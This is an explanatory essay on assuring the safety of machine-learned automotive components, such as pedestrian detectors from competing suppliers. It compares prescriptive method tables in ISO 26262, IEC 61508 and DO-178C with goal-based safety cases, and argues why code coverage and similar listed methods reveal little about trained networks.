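# Goal-based safety assurance of machine-learned components from different suppliers

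## Safety assurance, learned components and the supply chain

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that tries to establish justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It developed around aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and weapons, and the car industry has had its own standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, since 2011. Engineers increasingly have to assure learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. A carmaker often buys such a component from another company and then has to judge its safety largely from documents that the supplier wrote.

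### Acceptable risk and the safety case

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the chain of definitions the car industry relies on. Harm means physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason creates a hazard, whether or not anyone is following closely enough to hit it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so needless braking that causes a bruise once in ten million kilometres carries less risk than needless braking that causes a death just as often. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards.

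Developers set an acceptance criterion for risk rather than aim for zero, which would keep every car off the road. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a companion to ISO 26262 for systems that rely on sensing their surroundings, gives two examples. A developer can derive a tolerable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics, or compare the push from an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with that from a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. Another popular criterion, positive risk balance, requires that an automated vehicle cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen object to using it as the only test, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish.

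An integrity level sets how much effort developers should put into addressing a hazard. Cars have four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A, the least stringent, to D. Developers choose the level from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone) and the controllability. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Unwanted full braking at motorway speed would ordinarily get a higher level than a parking chime that fails to sound. The level determines which requirements of ISO 26262 apply, including how strongly its method tables recommend each verification technique.

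A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The wording goes back to a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, adopted it. For an emergency brake, one claim might be that the car brakes without cause less than once in a stated distance, with records of test drives as evidence. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, for instance city streets below 60 km/h in dry weather. The safety case in ISO 26262 is narrower than the one in UL 4600 because it covers only harm from malfunctions. Under UL 4600, the people who write the case also decide what "safe" means in it, as Koopman and Widen point out, and two companies may decide differently.

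Assurance consists of grounds for believing that a system is safe, and a system can be safe even when no one has such grounds. Two brake units may fail equally rarely, but a buyer who has test records for only one has assurance only about that one.

### How a learned component is made and how it errs

Most learned components in vehicles come from supervised learning, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in terms of two functions in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. People collect inputs, such as camera images, and label each one, for example by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The pairs of inputs and labels, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), make up the training set. An unknown function f maps each input to its correct output, y = f(x), and training searches for a function h that approximates f. A program runs h on the training inputs, computes a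 loss (a number that grows as the outputs stray from the labels) and adjusts the parameters of h, often millions of them, to reduce the loss. Nobody writes f down, because a high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers and no engineer could state in rules which combinations of them amount to a pedestrian. The data replace the detailed specification that a programmer would otherwise work from.

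A model that does well on its training images may still do badly on new ones, so developers test it on images that were not used in training. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, which was run in a simulator. Under the process it follows, developers train the model on development data, check it along the way on internal test data, and keep verification data from influencing training at all. Verification data need this protection because a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing its test results gradually fits the model to the test.

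A programmer can usually fix an ordinary program by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a learned detector that misses a man carrying a ladder has no such line. Its parameters are exactly as training left them, and its output may be right again in the next frame. Since nobody can list all possible images, the developer has to describe errors mainly by how often the component is wrong over some population of inputs.

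*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of a safety requirement for a learned component, which must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The figure of 95% starts from an analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The software that decides whether to brake does not need a detection in every frame, because the camera supplies many frames of each sign. The 80 metres come from the car's top speed and its braking in the worst road conditions. Further requirements limit false detections, because stopping unnecessarily could cause a rear-end collision, and allow an error of at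 most 1.2 metres in the sign's position.

A rate of this kind depends on the mix of inputs behind it. If w is the share of test frames that come from a given condition and e is the error rate in that condition, the overall rate is the sum

r = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

over all the conditions in the test. Take an imaginary pedestrian detector that misses people in 2% of daytime frames and 11% of night-time frames. A test with daytime images alone gives a miss rate of 2%. A test with a third of its images from the night gives ⅔ × 2% + ⅓ × 11% = 5%. The detector is the same in both tests.

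The rate also does not show how the misses cluster. Suppose a test follows 100 pedestrians for 100 frames each and the detector misses 5% of the 10,000 frames. It may have missed each pedestrian for five frames, a fraction of a second, and the car would still have braked every time. Or it may have missed five of the pedestrians in all 100 frames.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

When a detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake, the cause may be a fault, which ISO 26262 defines as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. For example, a solder joint on the camera board may have cracked, or a programmer may have swapped the height and width of the image. But the camera may also be in perfect order and the software exactly what its developers meant to build, while the model is unable to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge. ISO 21448 calls this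 a functional insufficiency. That standard covers systems that can behave hazardously even though they are free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and ISO singles out machine learning as an area where this is likely to matter.

A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a technical inability to do what the specification requires. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) illustrates both with an object detector. Its developers may have chosen a detection range that is too short for the roads on which the car will drive, or the detector may find too few obstacles within the right range. Either weakness has an effect only when a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, brings it out. In ISO's example, a car with automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception,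 and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led it to misread the sign.

A component's wrong output causes harm only through the rest of the car. A radar may detect a pedestrian whom the camera missed, and hazardous behaviour then requires a weakness in both sensors. Whether a weakness in a supplier's detector is dangerous therefore depends partly on the design of the rest of the car, which belongs to somebody else.

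Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its tracking system followed the front half of the bus but disregarded the back half, which the sensors had detected, and the taxi drove into it. Their account mentions no broken part. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies like this one could be considered design faults, but it keeps the two separate because they call for different remedies, and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it.

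*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this separation because developers must spend extra effort keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent. For vehicles that drive themselves, with a human as a fallback at most, ISO 21448 suggests that developers break a risk target for the whole vehicle down into performance they can verify in each component, but the paper finds the standard vague about how to do this. A carmaker that cannot do it cannot tell a supplier what miss rate would be good enough.

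A safety case for a learned detector has to deal with both faults and insufficiencies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) lists insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate sources of risk in AI components. Hawkins's stop-sign example covers only the insufficiencies, on the assumption that the chip and the ordinary software have been dealt with elsewhere. This division of labour is reasonable as long as that work has been done.

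### Who does what in the supply chain

A car with emergency braking may contain the work of a dozen companies. A component supplier makes a single part, such as the camera, the processor or the trained detector. A system supplier combines such parts into a working unit, such as a complete braking assistant. The vehicle maker, called the integrator, builds the units into a car and is responsible for the safety of the whole. One company can have several of these roles, and a system supplier is also a customer of the company that trained the detector.

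ISO 26262 calls this arrangement distributed development and requires customer and supplier to record in a development interface agreement who carries out each safety activity and which evidence each side will review or hand over. The agreement matters a great deal for a learned component. If the supplier has agreed to deliver only a summary of its test results, with no information about the test images, the carmaker has little means of finding out later how many of them showed a street at night.

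The integrator is responsible for the safety of the whole system because a detector on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Paterson and colleagues argue that safety claims about a component are meaningful only with respect to the surrounding system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards. The same detector might be adequate in a slow campus shuttle but dangerous in a car at 100 km/h. Suppliers therefore attach assumptions of use to their claims, which are conditions the integrator must meet for the claims to hold. Some concern ordinary details of installation. ISO 21448 mentions, for example, the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and the vibration that a badly chosen mounting passes to a sensor.

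An assessor is a person or body, independent of the developers, that judges the result. ISO distinguishes an audit, which examines whether a company's process meets its objectives, from an assessment, which examines whether the product achieves the objectives of the standard. It sets a required degree of independence for every assessment. An assessor may work for an outside firm or a separate department of the developers' company.

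In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces specific tests, most of them for conventional safety features, and can demand a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that its defect cases rest on patterns of incidents, so they generally begin after the cars are on the road. In countries that apply the UN rules on automated driving, an approval authority examines the vehicle before it goes on sale. In both systems the regulator deals mainly with the vehicle maker, and normally sees a supplier's safety case for a detector only as part of the carmaker's own.

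### Two detectors, two safety cases

In this invented example, a carmaker wants emergency braking that stops for pedestrians on city streets, day and night, at up to 60 km/h. It has already chosen the camera and the brake controller, and it can buy the pedestrian detector from supplier A or supplier B. Each supplier sends a safety case whose main claim is that its detector is acceptably safe for this use.

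Supplier A reports that its detector found the pedestrian in 98% of test frames within 50 metres. The test used 400,000 frames, all recorded on real roads in daylight. Supplier B reports 95% over the same distance, from 90,000 frames, a third of them at night and some from a simulator. A's safety department, which is separate from its developers, assessed A's case, and B paid an outside firm to assess B's.

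The carmaker would be unwise to choose by the headline figure. The imaginary detector with a 2% miss rate by day and 11% by night would have scored 98% on A's mix of images and 95% on B's, so B's product might be as good as A's or better. Borg and colleagues concluded from their training data that simulation is least trustworthy for negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. If the same holds for B's simulated test images, B's figures for needless braking deserve less weight than those for missed pedestrians.

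The carmaker also needs grounds for believing any claim that the two detectors miss pedestrians equally often, and the suppliers offer different grounds. A has far more real images but none taken at night, while B has fewer images but a more independent assessor. It would be easier for the carmaker, or a regulator reviewing both cases, to judge whether the detectors are equally well assured if both suppliers had carried out the same activities from the same list. Standards for safety-related software have long relied on such lists.

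## Prescriptive and goal-based standards

A standard is prescriptive if it requires every supplier to carry out the same activities. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, explain the alternative using a cliff as an example. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high along the edge. A goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over and leaves the method open. The owner could still install a rail, but a dense hedge or a footpath fifty metres inland might work as well.

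An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but has to judge whether the hedge would stop a running child and whether it will be as dense in winter as in summer. Goal-based rules therefore usually also require evidence and an argument that the chosen means achieves the goal. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the UK's aviation regulator, stress that producing a safe system is not enough, because the regulator also needs explicit evidence that the risks are tolerable.

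A prescriptive standard generally fixes the activities or methods by which a developer shows compliance, while a goal-based standard fixes what the developer must show and lets the developer choose and justify the means. For example, a prescriptive standard for the software of an emergency brake might require a review of every line of code and a particular kind of test. A goal-based standard might require the developer to show that the rate of needless braking is below a tolerable limit. The developer could then offer tests, a mathematical proof or records from cars already on the road, but would have to explain why that evidence is sufficient.

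### Means and ends

Regulators also use the terms "performance-based" and "management-based", but not consistently. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a comparison of rules for pipelines and offshore oil, therefore classifies rules in two ways. The first is whether a rule commands a means, such as an action or a device, or an end, meaning a result that the company must achieve or avoid. The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The examples in the grid come from the 2018 report, with the common label for each type in brackets.

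| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve (prescriptive) | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time (performance-based) |
| **Macro** | Set up and run a safety management programme (management-based) | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (general duty, liability) |

The choice of cell determines what an inspector has to do. Checking a valve takes a moment. Measuring a result can require expensive tests, and the National Academies warn that these are sometimes too unreliable to verify compliance. Judging a safety management programme requires the expertise to review plans that differ from company to company. A general duty mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, and a company that thinks an accident unlikely, or expects bankruptcy to limit what it would pay, may not take the threat of liability seriously.

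The committee classes goal-based and safety case regulation as macro-means rules because they require a company to analyse its risks, decide what to do about them and write this down. They do not require a measured reduction in accidents, which would be hard to demonstrate for disasters that are already rare. The committee suggests that people call these rules performance-based because they leave a company about as much freedom as a rule that sets a result.

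On this grid, the cliff rule's duty to prevent falls is an end, and its duty to show in advance that nobody will fall is a means. A regulator who has to approve the cliff path before it opens can check only whether the owner has made a convincing case, and a carmaker buying a detector is in the same position. Two suppliers can both comply with a rule that requires a safety case even if one supplier's detector is much worse than the other's, unless the rule or the contract also sets a required result.

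The committee had binding government rules in mind, whereas an industry standard binds a company only when a law, contract or regulator invokes it. The grid still fits standards reasonably well. The method tables of ISO 26262 are micro-means, while its requirements for a hazard analysis and a safety case are macro-means. UL 4600 is also macro-means. The US government's vehicle safety standards are micro-level because they cover areas such as lighting, stability and braking separately, and a test of stopping distance is a micro-end. The power to demand a recall comes closest to a macro-end. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, 95% of frames within 80 metres, would be a micro-end if a carmaker wrote it into a contract. It would set the same target for every supplier without specifying how to train a model.

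### How a method table works

A method table grades how strongly each verification method is recommended at each integrity level. Many standards include methods that measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. A modest requirement is that the tests run every statement at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is much stricter and requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

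Suppose a conventional program brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. Three tests are enough for MC/DC. In one, both conditions are true and the program must brake. In each of the other two, a different condition is false and the program must not brake. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024.

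Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, recommends MC/DC as a coverage measure for ASIL A, B and C (marked "+") and highly recommends it for ASIL D ("++"). Other tables in the standard use "o" where it makes no recommendation for or against a method. LDRA's *ISO 26262*, a guide from a maker of software testing tools, gives automatic braking as an example of an ASIL D system. A function whose failure calls for no special safety measures is rated QM (quality management), which is below ASIL A.

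The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and grades techniques by the safety integrity level the software has to support, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (IEC, 2010). Part 3 lists full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) as "recommended" for SIL 1 to 3 and "highly recommended" for SIL 4.

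DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, also includes MC/DC, but as an objective that is either required or not. The table below compares the three standards. Their levels are not equivalent because each standard derives them differently.

| Full MC/DC in | Lowest level | | | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 Part 6 (ASIL A to D) | + | + | + | ++ |
| IEC 61508 Part 3 (SIL 1 to 4) | R | R | R | HR |
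| DO-178C (levels D to A) | not required | not required | not required | required |

Neither of the two recommendation tables makes MC/DC compulsory. In ISO 26262, a letter in front of a row marks it as one of several alternatives. The developer must apply a combination of methods appropriate to the ASIL, which may include methods the table does not list, and should prefer the more strongly recommended ones. The developer must also explain why the combination meets the requirement that the table supports. Where rows have only numbers, the developer applies all the recommended methods but may replace one with an unlisted method if they explain why.

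IEC 61508 gives developers similar freedom. *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a help page from the industrial controls manufacturer Omron, explains that the standard's software tables are recommendations and that developers may choose techniques from outside them. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique should record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The page adds that no algorithm for combining techniques guarantees success, and that some clauses require developers to justify their choice even if they follow every recommendation.

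A developer can justify using the most strongly recommended methods by citing the table, but one who proposes an unlisted method must persuade an assessor who may never have seen it. Most companies probably stay with the list, particularly when a customer is waiting for delivery. The tables also change slowly. Lecture notes on IEC 61508 from the University of Edinburgh describe its catalogue of techniques as in need of significant updating, but describe the parts on coding, reuse, architecture, and verification and validation as still quite relevant. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of the software part, keeps the tables. Its guide to selecting techniques is normative, so a company must follow it to claim compliance, and its more detailed tables are informative, meaning guidance.

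### DO-178C and its objectives

DO-178C is prescriptive in a different way from the two method tables. It sets objectives for the products of development, most of which require a document, a design or a set of tests to have some property. For example, reviews must establish that the software requirements satisfy the requirements for the aircraft system, and tests must show that the program meets its requirements. The standard also specifies the records the developer must use to show this, but it leaves the programming language, the design method and most of the tools to the developer.

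The number of objectives depends on the consequences of failure. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and 26 at level D, where the effect would be minor. Someone other than the author has to check some of these objectives, and the share that need this independent check also rises with the level. A supplier of flight control software and a supplier of cabin lighting software may therefore use the same design tools but have to give the regulator very different amounts of evidence.

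Compliance with DO-178B was for about two decades the main way to get regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ’78*). Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Holloway's project was to write out the assurance case that he takes to be implicit in DO-178C. Meeting all the standard's objectives is supposed to justify confidence in the software, but the standard does not set out an argument for why those particular objectives should do so.

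Whether DO-178C counts as prescriptive depends on the comparison. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, class both DO-178B and IEC 61508 as highly prescriptive because they rest on compliance with a defined process. A list of objectives gives a developer more choice than a table of techniques, but much less than a safety case regime, because the objectives fix what the developer must show. The MC/DC objective at level A comes close to requiring a specific technique, and a company cannot replace it simply by writing a rationale, as it could with the corresponding row of ISO 26262.

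### The case for goals

According to Penny and colleagues, two official reports were major reasons why British regulators began to explore goal-based rules. Lord Robens's committee on safety and health at work reported in 1972. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, reported in 1990.

According to the reports, one shortcoming of prescriptive rules is that they shift responsibility away from the company. If a company has only to carry out the listed actions, doing so fulfils its legal duty. When an accident happens anyway, people blame the rules and whoever wrote them, although the law makes the company responsible for safety. Under a goal, the owner of the cliff cannot excuse a death by pointing out that the rail was one metre high, as the rule required.

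Prescriptive standards also become outdated, because they record the lessons of past accidents and the best engineering practice from when they were written. In an industry that changes quickly, they may forbid what has since become best practice, or following them may create a new danger. Penny and colleagues think the innovator is better placed than the regulator to ensure the safety of a new design. Bull, writing for ASCOS, a European project on the certification of aviation systems, says that innovative designs often cannot comply with prescriptive aircraft rules. But Bull also calls these rules an established and effective way to make sure that new aircraft benefit from the lessons of old ones.

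Penny and colleagues also argue that prescribing particular methods can restrict trade by shutting out foreign companies that use other, equally good ones. Goals let a supplier from another country or industry use the evidence it already has, but the regulator must then ensure what they call "parity of assurance" between companies that followed different standards. Penny and colleagues met this problem while developing SW01, a set of British rules for air traffic software that grades how rigorous the evidence for each requirement has to be. A carmaker with two suppliers faces much the same difficulty.

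Rules can also lead companies to satisfy their wording but not their purpose. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which concluded that the regulatory system had turned people into "rule-following automatons" and that their training put too little weight on the principles of reactor safety. The review also cites studies that blame creative compliance with detailed accounting rules for the failures of Enron and WorldCom. These cases are evidence that rules can produce bad habits, but they do not show that the same companies would have behaved better under goal-based regulation.

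### The case for prescription

A prescriptive standard lists what is required, so a developer can plan and price the work before it begins. Under a goal-based standard, the developer has to predict what the regulator will accept, and may find out late in the project that the regulator is not convinced by the safety argument. Decker notes that precise rules tell companies in advance what they may do. They also limit the regulator's discretion, which matters to a small supplier who fears that a large one will negotiate better terms.

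Prescription also sets a minimum, since even a company with poor judgement will have done what is on the list. Decker found that some regulators keep prescriptive rules mainly where bad practice is common, the hazard is obvious, the risk is high, or they want as little uncertainty as possible. Some of the writers he surveys argue that rules will always be necessary as a backstop where a mistake could cause a widespread catastrophe, as at a nuclear plant. The Three Mile Island inquiry blamed a culture of rule-following, which is in tension with this argument, but rules can be a backstop without making up the whole regime.

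Prescriptive standards also make checking easier, because an inspector can compare a record of activities with a list. This advantage is smaller for software than for valves. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide to assessing software against that one part of the standard, is 98 pages long.

Goal-based standards are hard for companies to work with. Penny and colleagues report that after several years of goal-based defence standards in Britain, some contractors still found it difficult to make a reasonable argument or supply convincing evidence. They give three reasons. Safety experts are scarce, and a hired expert may not know the industry or how the product was developed. Companies treat safety as an add-on, so the expert has to justify a design after it is finished. And the evidence may not exist, for example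 because nobody recorded how many hours the product had been running when faults occurred. Worked examples would help newcomers, but most safety cases are commercially confidential.

Decker describes a similar pattern in other industries. Small firms tend to do too much or too little when nobody tells them exactly what is enough, and they pay consultants to tell them. Some companies have also misread a move to goals as a sign that the regulator will be less strict. Lack of accountability has been another concern, because a regulator who sets only goals can blame companies for failures, just as a company that follows rules can blame the regulator.

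### The gap between a good process and a safe product

Method tables rest on the assumption that software developed by better methods fails less often, which Habli and colleagues examine closely. IEC 61508 attaches a range of failure rates to each SIL. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 3 means a dangerous failure less than once in 10 million hours on average, and SIL 4 less than once in 100 million. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware, which wears out and breaks at random, by collecting statistics on large numbers of parts. Software, by contrast, fails because someone made a mistake in its specification or design, and it fails whenever it receives inputs that trigger the mistake.

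Tests can put a number on the failure rate of software, but only a modest one. Habli and colleagues give the limit of what testing can generally demonstrate before release as between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000. The target for the most critical aircraft software is one in a billion hours. Running a program for a billion hours would take

10⁹ hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 114,155 years,

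which is the figure that they cite from an earlier paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. Standards respond to this by asking about the process. Since the developer cannot demonstrate the rate, the standard requires more rigorous work for higher levels, and DO-178B states outright that its software levels do not imply any failure rate.

A failure rate describes how the software behaves, whereas compliance with a process is a reason for confidence in it. Habli and colleagues call the difference an inductive gap, because a failure rate does not follow with certainty from compliance. For example, a team could review every line of a braking program and reach full MC/DC without anyone having written down that the brake must release when the driver accelerates out of danger. Every test would pass, and the car would still be unsafe.

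Felix Redmill pointed out that the processes assigned to each safety integrity level (SIL) come from value judgements, and that following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL. John McDermid said that the evidence does not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he added that his assessment was not conclusive. If he is right, the integrity level on a supplier's certificate is a better indication of how hard the supplier worked than of how often the product will fail.

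Habli and colleagues want developers to fill the gap with an explicit argument about the product. In their example, two software components built in different ways guard against the premature launch of an air-to-air missile. If the missile can launch prematurely only when both components fail, and they fail independently, the probabilities multiply, so two components that each fail once in 10,000 occasions would fail together once in 100 million. Each component can then meet a looser target than the function as a whole. This part of the argument concerns failure rates directly, but it doesn't hold if both components contain the same mistake.

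The argument for each individual component rests on confidence rather than numbers. Tests and a mathematical analysis of its behaviour support the claim that the component does its job. Process records then show that this evidence deserves trust, for instance by documenting that the testers were independent of the designers and that the test cases covered every safety requirement.

Habli and colleagues accept that deciding how much confidence a goal-based argument justifies will always be subjective, and that its author and reader have to agree on it. But the reader can see where the judgement lies and dispute it. Under a purely prescriptive standard, they point out, the software engineer can report only that the team followed the process for its level. That information is of little use to an engineer responsible for a whole car.

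### Comparing the two approaches

In 2013 Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid at the University of York compared the two approaches on a single example, the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system. They worked out how a developer would assure it, first with an explicit assurance case and then under prescriptive guidelines. They compared the results for clarity, rationale, ease of review, predictability and effort, and consulted a small number of practitioners.

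They concluded that the approaches complement each other. An explicit argument is crucial for explaining how the evidence supports the safety of the software, even when the developer must also follow a prescriptive standard. This fits Holloway's attempt to recover the argument behind DO-178C, since its objectives specify what a developer must produce but not why it should be convincing. However, the comparison involved only one braking system and a few practitioners, so it cannot establish which approach costs more or leads to fewer accidents. The five criteria concern how well people can produce and judge assurance, and a clear, easily reviewed case does not necessarily mean a safer aircraft.

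Broader evidence is scarce, partly because the accidents in question are so rare. If a regime reduces the frequency of disasters from one in 50 years to one in 100, a regulator could spend a career without seeing the difference. The National Academies committee found that claims about the merits of different types of rule are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on how well they work is lacking. Decker also found little empirical work.

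Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people expect of developers and regulators. People who think companies will use their freedom to find better solutions will favour goals, and those who expect them to do less will favour rules. Researchers could in principle test these expectations by checking whether companies under a goal choose better methods than the old lists required, or how often regulators reject weak arguments. Until someone has done this on a large scale, the safest inference is that goals work well only where developers have the skill to build a safety argument and regulators have the skill to reject a weak one.

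### Hybrid standards

Decker finds that purely prescriptive and purely goal-based regulation are both rare, and that regulators usually combine the two. A regulator may set a goal and publish a "safe harbour", a method that it will accept as sufficient without further argument. The owner of the cliff would have to prevent falls, and a one-metre rail would be enough, but an owner who preferred the hedge could make a case for it. Other regulators start from rules and allow exceptions.

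The safe harbour appeals to companies with little safety expertise because they can simply follow the list. It also brings back some of the problems of prescription. If nearly every company uses the approved method, the regulator will see few arguments for anything else and may become poor at judging them. Companies that rely on the method may also not notice when it becomes outdated, since nobody has asked them to consider whether it still works.

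Another hybrid approach requires both a safety case and compliance with standards. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes how the British nuclear regime requires operators to produce safety cases and sets them high-level goals instead of detailed rules. Where a system's reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's assessment principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards and practices throughout the software's life. Defence Standard 00-56, the British military standard behind the usual definition of a safety case, is more goal-based, with a small number of high-level objectives and a required safety argument. Penny and colleagues think the two approaches can be combined without conflict. Compliance with a standard can be useful evidence within a safety case, especially for claims that the developer kept track of versions and implemented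 every requirement, but the developer will probably need evidence about the product as well.

ISO 26262 is also a hybrid, since it contains method tables and requires a safety case. This helps a carmaker compare suppliers of the ordinary software in a braking system. If two suppliers both report full MC/DC at ASIL D, the carmaker knows that they met the same measure of test coverage, and it can use their safety cases to find out whether they tested against the right requirements. The tables help far less with the trained detector, which has no written decisions for a test to cover.

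## Why fixed lists of verification methods fit learned models badly

The case against using the existing method tables for learned components has five premises:

1. A method earns its place on a list because it finds or prevents a known kind of fault in software that has a full specification.
2. A learned component has no full specification.
3. Measures of how much code the tests exercise reveal little about a neural network, because its code is the same whatever it has learned.
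4. The errors that remain are statistical, and developers cannot remove all of them.
5. Methods for learned models change faster than committees revise standards.

If all of this is true, a supplier could carry out every listed activity on a pedestrian detector and the carmaker would still not know how often the detector misses people. The other premises concern lists written for ordinary code, but slow revision would also be a problem for a new list written for neural networks.

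### What the listed methods are for

The software part of ISO 26262's first edition lists 83 methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) sorts them by how they deal with faults. Best practices, such as naming conventions and limits on complexity, prevent faults. Verification and testing find faults so that developers can repair them. Fault tolerance, such as running a second program in parallel, stops the remaining faults from causing harm.

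Most verification methods compare the software with a statement of what it should do. Under ISO 26262, developers refine each safety requirement in steps, from the vehicle down to a single software unit, and check each step against the one before. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that the standard requires this kind of evidence for individual software components as well as for the system.

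The premise that the listed methods depend on a complete specification fits verification methods better than the rest of the list. A developer can measure how much memory a program uses without a complete specification, and a parallel program is useful however good or bad the paperwork is. Ordinary software also often lacks a full specification. For the braking program, nobody had written down that the brake must release when the driver accelerates. Even so, the developer of an ordinary program can usually say what fault a listed method is supposed to catch, which is much harder for a network.

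### The missing specification

Salay and Czarnecki show why a pedestrian is hard to specify. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But a rule that accepted only such objects would miss a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden behind a parked van. The rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall excludes lamp posts but admits dogs and dustbins. A computer also could not apply the first rule to an image without recognising legs and heads, which nobody has fully defined either.

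The training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only the images it contains, while a specification covers every possible case. Dangerous situations are often rare, so they may be scarce in the data.

The premise is still too sweeping. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that the requirement to identify pedestrians is complete at its own abstract level and that a developer can trace it to a hazard. But nobody can specify how that requirement translates to pixels.

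Developers can also write partial specifications, which constrain the output without fixing it for every input. One kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output as it was. If F is the detector, I an image and g an operation that shifts the image one pixel to the right or adds falling snow, the detector should satisfy

F(g(I)) = F(I).

A tester can check this on any image, even an unlabelled one, because if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. But a detector that misses the same person with and without snow passes the check.

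In some cases the developer can avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. Salay and Czarnecki think that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be fully specified and that programmers could implement it with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. The stricter requirement is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

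### Three listed methods applied to one detector

Suppose supplier A applies three methods from ISO 26262 to its pedestrian detector: code review, requirements-based tests and branch coverage. The supplier's 400,000 test frames all show daylight.

In a code review, colleagues would read the code that loads the image, resizes it, multiplies it by the parameters layer by layer and turns the result into boxes around people. They might well find that a programmer had swapped the image's height and width. But the parameters are millions of numbers in a separate file, and reviewers cannot tell from reading them whether the detector will find a person in a dark coat.

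Salay and Czarnecki call this obstacle non-interpretability. They add that a reviewer who could follow the model's reasoning could find bad logic in it without a written specification, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Some software estimates which features of an image led to a particular output. It could reveal that the detector relied on the image's average brightness, which may correlate with the presence of pedestrians in the training data but does not cause it. However, each explanation covers only one output.

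Requirements-based tests suit the detector better. If the requirement is to find the pedestrian in 95% of frames where they are within 50 metres, the test shows whether the detector did so on the test frames. Supplier A would pass with 98%. But the requirement does not specify which frames to test, so an assessor who reads "requirements-based test: done" would not learn that night images are missing. Supplier B could make the same entry for its different mixture of frames.

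Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches (the possible outcomes of its if-statements) that the tests have taken. A network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every image, so testing it on a single photograph may exercise nearly all of its code. If someone replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but the same photograph would still exercise the same code. Branch coverage does help with the code around the network, where it can reveal, for example, that no test has exercised the lines that merge two overlapping boxes.

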